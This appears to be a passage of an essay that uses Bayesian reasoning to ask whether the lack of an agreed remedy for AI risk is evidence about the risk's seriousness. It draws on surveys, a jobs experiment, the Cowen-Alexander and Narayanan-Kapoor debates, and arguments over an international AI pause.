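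The survey did ask about priority, using the Center for AI Safety's sentence. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. Nearly everyone thought reducing the risk should be a global priority, including many who thought catastrophe was less than 50% likely. For comparison, Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the same sentence, and a 2024 survey in which only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did.

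### Economic warnings with a promised policy

The study closest to the question is about jobs rather than extinction. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Apart from a control group, everyone read one of three fictitious political statements about AI and automation:

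- The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised policies to protect workers.
- The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote the technology.
- The balanced statement described both possibilities and promised both kinds of policy.

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. When people wrote down arguments for or against intervention, those who had read the pessimistic statement were 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses. The warning, which came with a remedy, seems to have made people more concerned, or at least more likely to think of jobs.

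But every statement combined a forecast with a policy, so we can't tell how much either contributed. Readers of the pessimistic statement might have mentioned job losses as often, or more often, if it had contained no promise. Battiston and colleagues could have tested this by giving another group the same forecast without the promise.

The optimistic and balanced statements also made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. Perhaps some readers were happy to leave the matter to a politician who had promised to deal with it. Others may have become less worried because the forecast was better. The petition figures are a poor measure of how serious people think the problem is, since about 43% of all participants said they intended to sign one and only about 3% did.

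### Politicians and briefings

Evidence about lawmakers is much thinner. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* draws on surveys of local officials in 2022 and 2023, before most of the events that made AI a national political issue. Asking officials about both impacts and governance can show whether those who expect more harm also favour more regulation, but not whether an official would expect less harm if she knew of no workable policy.

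Battiston and colleagues suggest why politicians might stay quiet about AI even if they think it is serious. They found that AI and automation were not prominent in parties' platforms or social media posts in Europe and the United States, although most voters wanted intervention. Parties like issues that divide voters and mobilise their supporters, and the political statements in the experiment did neither. They add that parties may think it is too early to commit to a policy while AI's effects are uncertain. They were studying voters, so their explanation of politicians' behaviour is an inference, but it agrees with what Wildavsky and Kingdon wrote about officials.

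Campaigners who meet politicians have more direct experience. ControlAI, for example, campaigns for limits on advanced AI and briefs British parliamentarians. A campaign group's account of its meetings can help show what lawmakers ask and which points confuse them, but it is less reliable as evidence of what changed their minds. Lawmakers who agree to a meeting are probably more interested than those who don't, and the group has a reason to publicise its successes. If campaigners present a danger and a proposal in the same meeting, nobody can tell which persuaded a lawmaker who then supports them.

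People who brief lawmakers could learn more by asking each lawmaker twice how likely she thinks a catastrophe is, once before mentioning any proposal and again after describing it. In half of the meetings, chosen at random, they could discuss something else for the same length of time and ask the second question before describing the proposal. If estimates rose only among lawmakers who had already heard the proposal, that would suggest that the remedy had made the danger more believable. The lawmakers would have to answer privately, as in any survey of officials.

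Legislators at a public hearing are speaking to the public as well as to the witness, so the transcript doesn't show why one of them asks, "What would you have us do?" She may be convinced of the danger and looking for a bill to write, or she may know that the witnesses disagree and want everyone to hear it.

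## When the lack of an agreed remedy is evidence about seriousness

A legislator who asks several witnesses what to do about AI may get a different answer from each. Their disagreement is a reason to worry more if it would be more likely with a serious danger than with a minor one, a reason to worry less if it would be less likely, and no reason to do either if it would be equally likely.

### The odds test

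Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability after learning something new, turns this comparison into a formula:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(no agreed remedy | serious) / P(no agreed remedy | not serious)

The vertical bar means "if". The prior odds are the odds that a problem is serious before we consider whether it has a remedy, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The fraction is the likelihood ratio. The missing remedy should lower our estimate if the ratio is below 1, raise it if the ratio is above 1, and barely change it if the ratio is close to 1.

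Suppose a resident of the town hears about three problems and thinks each has a 30% chance of being serious, or odds of 3 to 7 (about 0.43).

- **Boilers.** Some people claim that a common type of boiler leaks dangerous fumes. Engineers have had forty years and plenty of money to study it, and a cheap valve would stop any leak. If the boilers were dangerous, somebody would probably have made the valve compulsory by now.
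- **A new solvent.** Laboratories learned to detect the solvent only last year, and it is very hard to remove from water. Nobody would have a remedy yet, whether or not it is poisonous.
- **A leak in the high street.** A crew can often clamp a small leak within a day, but a collapsed water main takes weeks. The next morning, the crew still has no fix.

The inputs in this table are illustrative.

| Problem | Chance of no agreed remedy if serious | Chance if not serious | Likelihood ratio | 30% becomes |
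|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 9% |
| New solvent | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 29% |
| Leak in the high street | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 45% |

So the lack of an agreed remedy can be good evidence of safety, no evidence at all, or a warning. Inaction is the strongest evidence of safety in the boiler case, because people tend to adopt cheap remedies for dangers they take seriously, as American makers of spray cans did with CFCs.

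The inputs are easier to choose if they are broken into steps. For a remedy to be in place, somebody has to discover it, experts have to agree on it, and those responsible have to adopt it. If the boilers were dangerous, the resident might put the chances of these steps at 95%, 95% and 90%. Multiplying them gives an 81% chance of a remedy and a 19% chance of none, close to the 0.2 in the table. If a new solvent were poisonous, she might put the chances at 40%, 50% and 50%, which leaves a 90% chance of no remedy.

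The lack of an agreed remedy justifies a large change in judgement only if it would be quite surprising for a serious problem. Halving the estimated probability that a problem is serious, from 30% to 15%, requires a likelihood ratio of about 0.41. If a minor problem would have a 95% chance of having no agreed remedy, the resident must believe that a serious one would have had at least a 61% chance of getting a remedy by now.

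She could also count the same evidence twice. If her 30% came from an engineer who already knew there was no remedy, he has probably allowed for that, and she shouldn't lower the figure again.

Finally, if the engineers are arguing over remedies, that may suggest the water is dangerous. But the resident can ask them whether it is, and once she has their answers, the argument over remedies adds little evidence.

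### When a missing remedy raises the expected harm

The lack of an agreed remedy can be a clue to how bad a problem is, and it also affects how much harm people will suffer if the problem is real.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster that would cost the town 100 units. If nobody does anything, the expected loss is 10. A remedy exists that would remove 80% of the harm, and the chance that the council adopts it is a. The expected loss is then

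10 × (1 − 0.8a).

The expected loss is 2.8 if adoption is 90% likely and 9.2 if it is 10% likely. The problem is equally serious in both cases, because seriousness doesn't depend on whether anyone will fix it. But a resident who learns that the council will probably not act should expect over three times as much harm.

This can outweigh any reassurance she takes from the council's inaction. Suppose she thought adoption was 90% likely, then learns that there is no agreement and that adoption is only 10% likely. With the likelihood ratio from the boiler example, her estimate of the danger falls from 10% to 2.4%, and the expected loss falls slightly, from 2.8 to 2.2. The expected loss instead rises to 8.8 with the ratio for the new solvent, and to 16 with the ratio for the leak. What she learns lowers the expected loss only if the likelihood ratio is below about 0.28.

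### Priority and the value of research

Low tractability can lower a problem's priority without making it less serious, which is why traffic lights at the junction could come before the well. But the lack of a remedy makes research more valuable, provided that the research has a realistic chance of success. Suppose a research programme has a one-in-five chance of finding a remedy that removes 80% of an expected loss of 10 units. If people have no remedy at present and would use a new one, the programme is worth 1.6 units. If they already have a remedy that removes 75% of the loss, the programme is worth only 0.1 units, because success would reduce the loss by just another half a unit. If there is no existing remedy but the chance of success is one in a thousand, the programme is worth 0.008 units, and the council would do better to buy the traffic lights.

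Which research is most useful also depends on why the remedy is missing. Suppose engineers know that either a filter or a new well would remove 8 of the 10 units of harm, but don't know which, and the town can afford only one. Guessing removes 4 units on average and knowing removes 8, so a study that settles the dispute is worth up to 4 units. If everyone already accepts the filter and the council won't buy it, another study of filters is worth almost nothing.

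### Warnings and investments

Critics of AI warnings sometimes point to how the people who issue them invest. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, made this argument in *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He thinks that people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe should buy put options, which give the owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price. If that price is far below today's, the options are cheap and pay out only in a crash. Few worriers buy them, and Cowen suggests that deep down the rest realise "it really won't be that bad after all".

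Cowen was answering the journalist Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees a real chance that it will kill everyone. Chivers thought betting against the market would be a mistake if the boom came, which he considered likelier, and pointless if everyone died. Cowen replied that worriers can keep their shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options as insurance. He argued that in most of the bad scenarios markets would crash well before everyone died, so there would be time to collect.

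How good this advice is depends on what a worrier believes. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe over the next 20 years, and that half of such catastrophes would begin with a crash she could profit from. Her chance of a payout is then 0.25% a year, so to break even she would need the puts to pay 400 times their price. Someone who gives a 50% chance of catastrophe within five years, and is sure that a crash would come first, would need only about ten times the price. Either of them might accept a loss on average, as people do with house insurance. But not buying puts is much stronger evidence that the second person is insincere than that the first is. *You can't really bet on doom*, which is critical of such bets, also accepts that betting against AI companies makes sense for people who expect a gradual catastrophe.

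In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, the blogger Matthew Yglesias (2026) objects that Cowen has the wrong bet in mind. He explains that people concerned about AI safety believe that AI will become transformative and that this could lead to extinction, and that the first belief matters most for an investor. Such people have mostly given him optimistic advice, such as buying shares in the chip company Nvidia, and some recommend options that pay out if the market rises quickly. He finds it "a little embarrassing", though, that their view is so hard to tell apart from optimism about AI.

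Some people have backed the first belief with money. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet on whether American GDP per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. At those stakes, MacAskill's side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%. The bet is evidence that his side takes rapid AI progress seriously, but it would pay the same whether the growth was safe or dangerous.

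Even if Cowen is right about what worriers privately believe, he has only shown that we should ignore their testimony. A resident who discovers that the loudest campaigner against the well still drinks from it should stop relying on him, but the discovery doesn't change the laboratory's readings.

### Warnings from a company that keeps building

A similar argument applies to AI companies. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the development of the most advanced AI. Within a week, Willison (2026) quoted a response from the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who pointed out that Anthropic used its own top model for research on more advanced AI. He thought a company that wanted to slow such research should stop using its best model for it, while letting everyone else have access. (Howard himself would rather make such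 research widely available than slow it down.)

Howard believes that the most advanced AI would then, by definition, stop improving. But another company could use the model to build a better one, and Anthropic would have given up its lead without slowing AI development. According to an analysis from Fudan University, Anthropic gave much the same reason for not pausing alone: a laboratory that stopped by itself would fall behind without making AI safer. Anthropic therefore wants laboratories in several countries to stop together, with some way of checking on each other.

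This reply explains why a company might keep building AI that it sincerely fears. A company that doesn't fear AI could use the same reply as an excuse, so Anthropic's behaviour is weak evidence of whether its fear is sincere. Its commercial position is a better reason to discount what it says. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic, then valued at $965 billion, had filed to go public days before its post, and that critics have long accused it of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by making them sound dangerously powerful.

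### Uncertainty about the danger

Cowen's earlier arguments had little to do with anyone's behaviour. In *There is no turning back on AI*, Cowen (2023) argued that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era could predict what would follow, and that nobody can predict the effects of AI either. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He also doubted that countries could cooperate at all, since they couldn't make the United Nations work or stop the war in Ukraine.

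Cowen separates the size of the danger from whether anyone has a workable plan. He thinks extinction is unlikely because of unpredictability. He opposes waiting because international cooperation is lacking, and he thinks a pause would let China take the lead. He supports research on alignment, meaning work to make AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it. In the same year, the description of an interview in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) again listed two separate complaints, that worriers need to make a more convincing case and that they are too willing to give up freedom to reduce an uncertain risk. When a friend asked in 2026 what could stop or significantly slow AI, Cowen answered, "Not much," which is a judgement of tractability that even someone terrified of AI could share.

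In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander objects to the 2023 essay's step from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien ship approaching the Earth, we would worry even though we had no idea what it would do. We also can't list a hundred things the aliens might do and give each a 1% chance, because the scenarios aren't equally likely and we can always invent more. Alexander puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33%, and he complains that Cowen calls it "a distant possibility" without saying whether that means 1% or 33%.

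The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more detailed case against relying on such figures in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They look for a method that could justify an estimate to a sceptic. Extinction from AI has no past cases to learn from, as insurers learn from past accidents, and no theory comparable to the physics that astronomers use to calculate the risk from asteroids. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median for people with a record of good forecasting was 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said at least 12%, and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

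A forecaster's record doesn't help much either. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability of an event, and another does too but never gives a figure below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, with one common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. Someone who greatly exaggerates small risks can therefore have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to join the groups that make forecasts about it.

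None of this depends on worried people lacking a plan. Narayanan and Kapoor object that restricting AI would have serious drawbacks, and that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a danger that reasonable people can doubt. They want policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they also argue that policy should aim to reduce uncertainty, which fits the calculation above about the value of research.

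One reader of the essay on probabilities replied that uncertainty about the risk of extinction also weakens the case against restricting AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase that risk, but if nobody can estimate it, it is hard to see how they can be confident of this. The reader added that policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

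### Why a serious danger might have no agreed remedy

One could argue that AI must be fairly safe because nobody has agreed on a remedy, though Cowen, Narayanan and Kapoor don't make this argument. It would be that researchers have debated the danger for many years, AI companies are rich, and their executives would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else, so if the danger were real, they would have agreed on a remedy by now. Under the test, AI would then be more like the boilers than the new solvent.

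One reply, which is only partly true, is that the problem is new. In 2023, Cowen made fun of arguments that had appeared on the forum LessWrong eleven years earlier, so people have had a long time to think about remedies. But for most of that time they had few powerful systems to study, so a researcher in 2012 could discuss how to control an advanced AI but couldn't test a method on one.

Another reply is that the remedies are difficult to carry out. Critics of a pause make this point better than its supporters do. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, accept that people could misuse AI, but warn against trying to keep dangerous capabilities from everyone. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was feasible only because the weapons need enriched uranium, and AI has no such bottleneck.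 Kapoor and Narayanan would rather make society more resilient to misuse, but say that governments have neglected this too, partly because of "sclerosis in the federal government".

Governments can therefore fail to adopt even a remedy that critics of AI restrictions like, however large or small the danger is.

Companies and countries also can't safely stop alone. *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (Internet Governance Project, 2026) argues that a moratorium would need the support of every government and every firm in the computer industry. The United States, China, Russia and others wouldn't trust each other enough to stop, each would gain by breaking the agreement, and nobody could enforce it against a powerful country. A moratorium that worked would require worldwide surveillance of computing. Anthropic has promised research on ways to check that others have stopped, but the Internet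 Governance Project replies that the hard part is getting rival countries to commit.

This is a strong argument against a pause, but if no country would agree to one even when the danger was grave, the absence of an agreement can't show that the danger is small. It is therefore hard for a critic to argue both that a pause is impossible and that people would have agreed on one by now if AI were dangerous. And if the group is right that a pause is impossible, people who already think the danger is serious should expect more harm, as the town should when its council is unlikely to act.

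The Internet Governance Project also doubts the danger, but for different reasons. Its researchers dispute that self-improving AI systems would become all-powerful, and point out that humans are still around three years after the first call for a pause. Those three years would count heavily against a prediction of extinction by 2026. They hardly affect an estimate for 2100, since we would expect to be alive now whether or not extinction came by then.

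There are also plans for dealing with the problem. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes one in which the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown, so that the change to superintelligence takes perhaps a decade instead of one year. People have proposed many other remedies, from liability to technical research, but they haven't agreed on one. One reader of Landau-Taylor's *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* doubted that a single coherent plan would even be desirable for such a complex and uncertain problem. If nobody knows which approach will work, it makes sense to try several, much as researchers test many drugs for the same disease.

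The last reply is that people who disagree about a remedy often agree about the danger, as many who signed AI warnings do. This is a good answer to anyone who treats disagreement about pauses as disagreement about whether AI is dangerous. But it applies only to people who do agree about the danger, and experts in the forecasting tournament were far apart on that question. Their disagreement is direct evidence that the case is unproven, and it would remain even if everyone agreed on a remedy.

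### The test applied to AI risk

Suppose "serious" means that advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe unless people take measures they wouldn't otherwise take. A sceptic, an undecided person and a worrier might all start with the same probability that the problem is serious, say 30%, and still draw different conclusions from the lack of an agreed remedy.

| Person | Chance of no agreed remedy if serious | Chance if not serious | Likelihood ratio | 30% becomes |
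|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 21% |
| Undecided | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 30% |
| Worrier | 0.95 | 0.7 | 1.36 | 37% |

The sceptic and the worrier disagree most obviously about how likely a remedy would be by now if the danger were serious. The sceptic thinks frightened executives and governments would have had a 40% chance of finding and adopting one. The worrier puts the chance at only 5%, because the research is difficult and competition makes it hard to stop.

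They also disagree about what would have happened if AI were fairly safe, though this gets less attention. The sceptic thinks people rarely agree on a remedy for a danger that doesn't exist. Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* contrasts the view that AI is a powerful technology spreading through fallible institutions with the view that it is a path towards systems people may be unable to control. Someone who holds the first view would expect a mixture of ordinary safety measures in hospitals, banks and power stations, rather than a single agreed remedy.

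The worrier replies that companies badly want AI systems that do what customers ask. If control were easy, these companies would have had a good chance of developing a reliable method by now, much as the crew would probably have clamped a small leak. The lack of a reliable method is therefore evidence that control is hard. This argument is reasonable, but it is about whether people can control AI, and it raises the probability of catastrophe only if uncontrolled systems would also be powerful and harmful.

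A second reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out another difficulty, which comes from the commercial demand for control. With asteroids, we can estimate the risk if nobody acts, then ask how much a programme to deflect them would reduce it. If people knew how to deflect every asteroid, the chance of a collision would be close to zero, but they would still need to do the deflecting. With AI, it is unclear what "if nobody acts" means, because making a system controllable is part of making a good product. One forecaster may include that work in her estimate while another leaves it out, so their figures could be very different even if they agree about everything that will happen.

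Still, the missing remedy matters much less than the starting estimate. The sceptic and the worrier end up at 21% and 37%, although they began with quite different assumptions about remedies. By comparison, the tournament's two medians, 3% and 0.38%, differ by a factor of eight. If we apply the sceptic's likelihood ratio to 3%, we get 1.9%. If we apply the worrier's ratio to 0.38%, we get 0.5%. The AI expert's figure is still almost four times as high, even with the assumptions about remedies working against it. (This exaggerates the effect of the missing remedy, if anything, because the forecasters already knew in 2022 that there was none.)

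Alexander shows why the starting estimate is hard to settle. Someone could conclude that the risk from AI is close to zero because none of the roughly one hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture killed everyone. Someone else could point to about a dozen times that a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, and conclude that the risk is close to 100%. Choosing between these comparisons requires an argument about what AI is like. Lohn (2026) notes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic risks from AI, so experts often have to guess. He recommends that policymakers also use methods that don't require a single probability. Trying a range of inputs, as in the table, is one simple way to do this.

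The strength of inaction as evidence can also change. If researchers developed a cheap and reliable way for countries to check on each other's AI development, rivalry would be a weaker excuse for not slowing down. If governments then examined the evidence of danger and still chose not to use the method, their inaction would be better evidence that the danger is small, at least to people who trust those governments.
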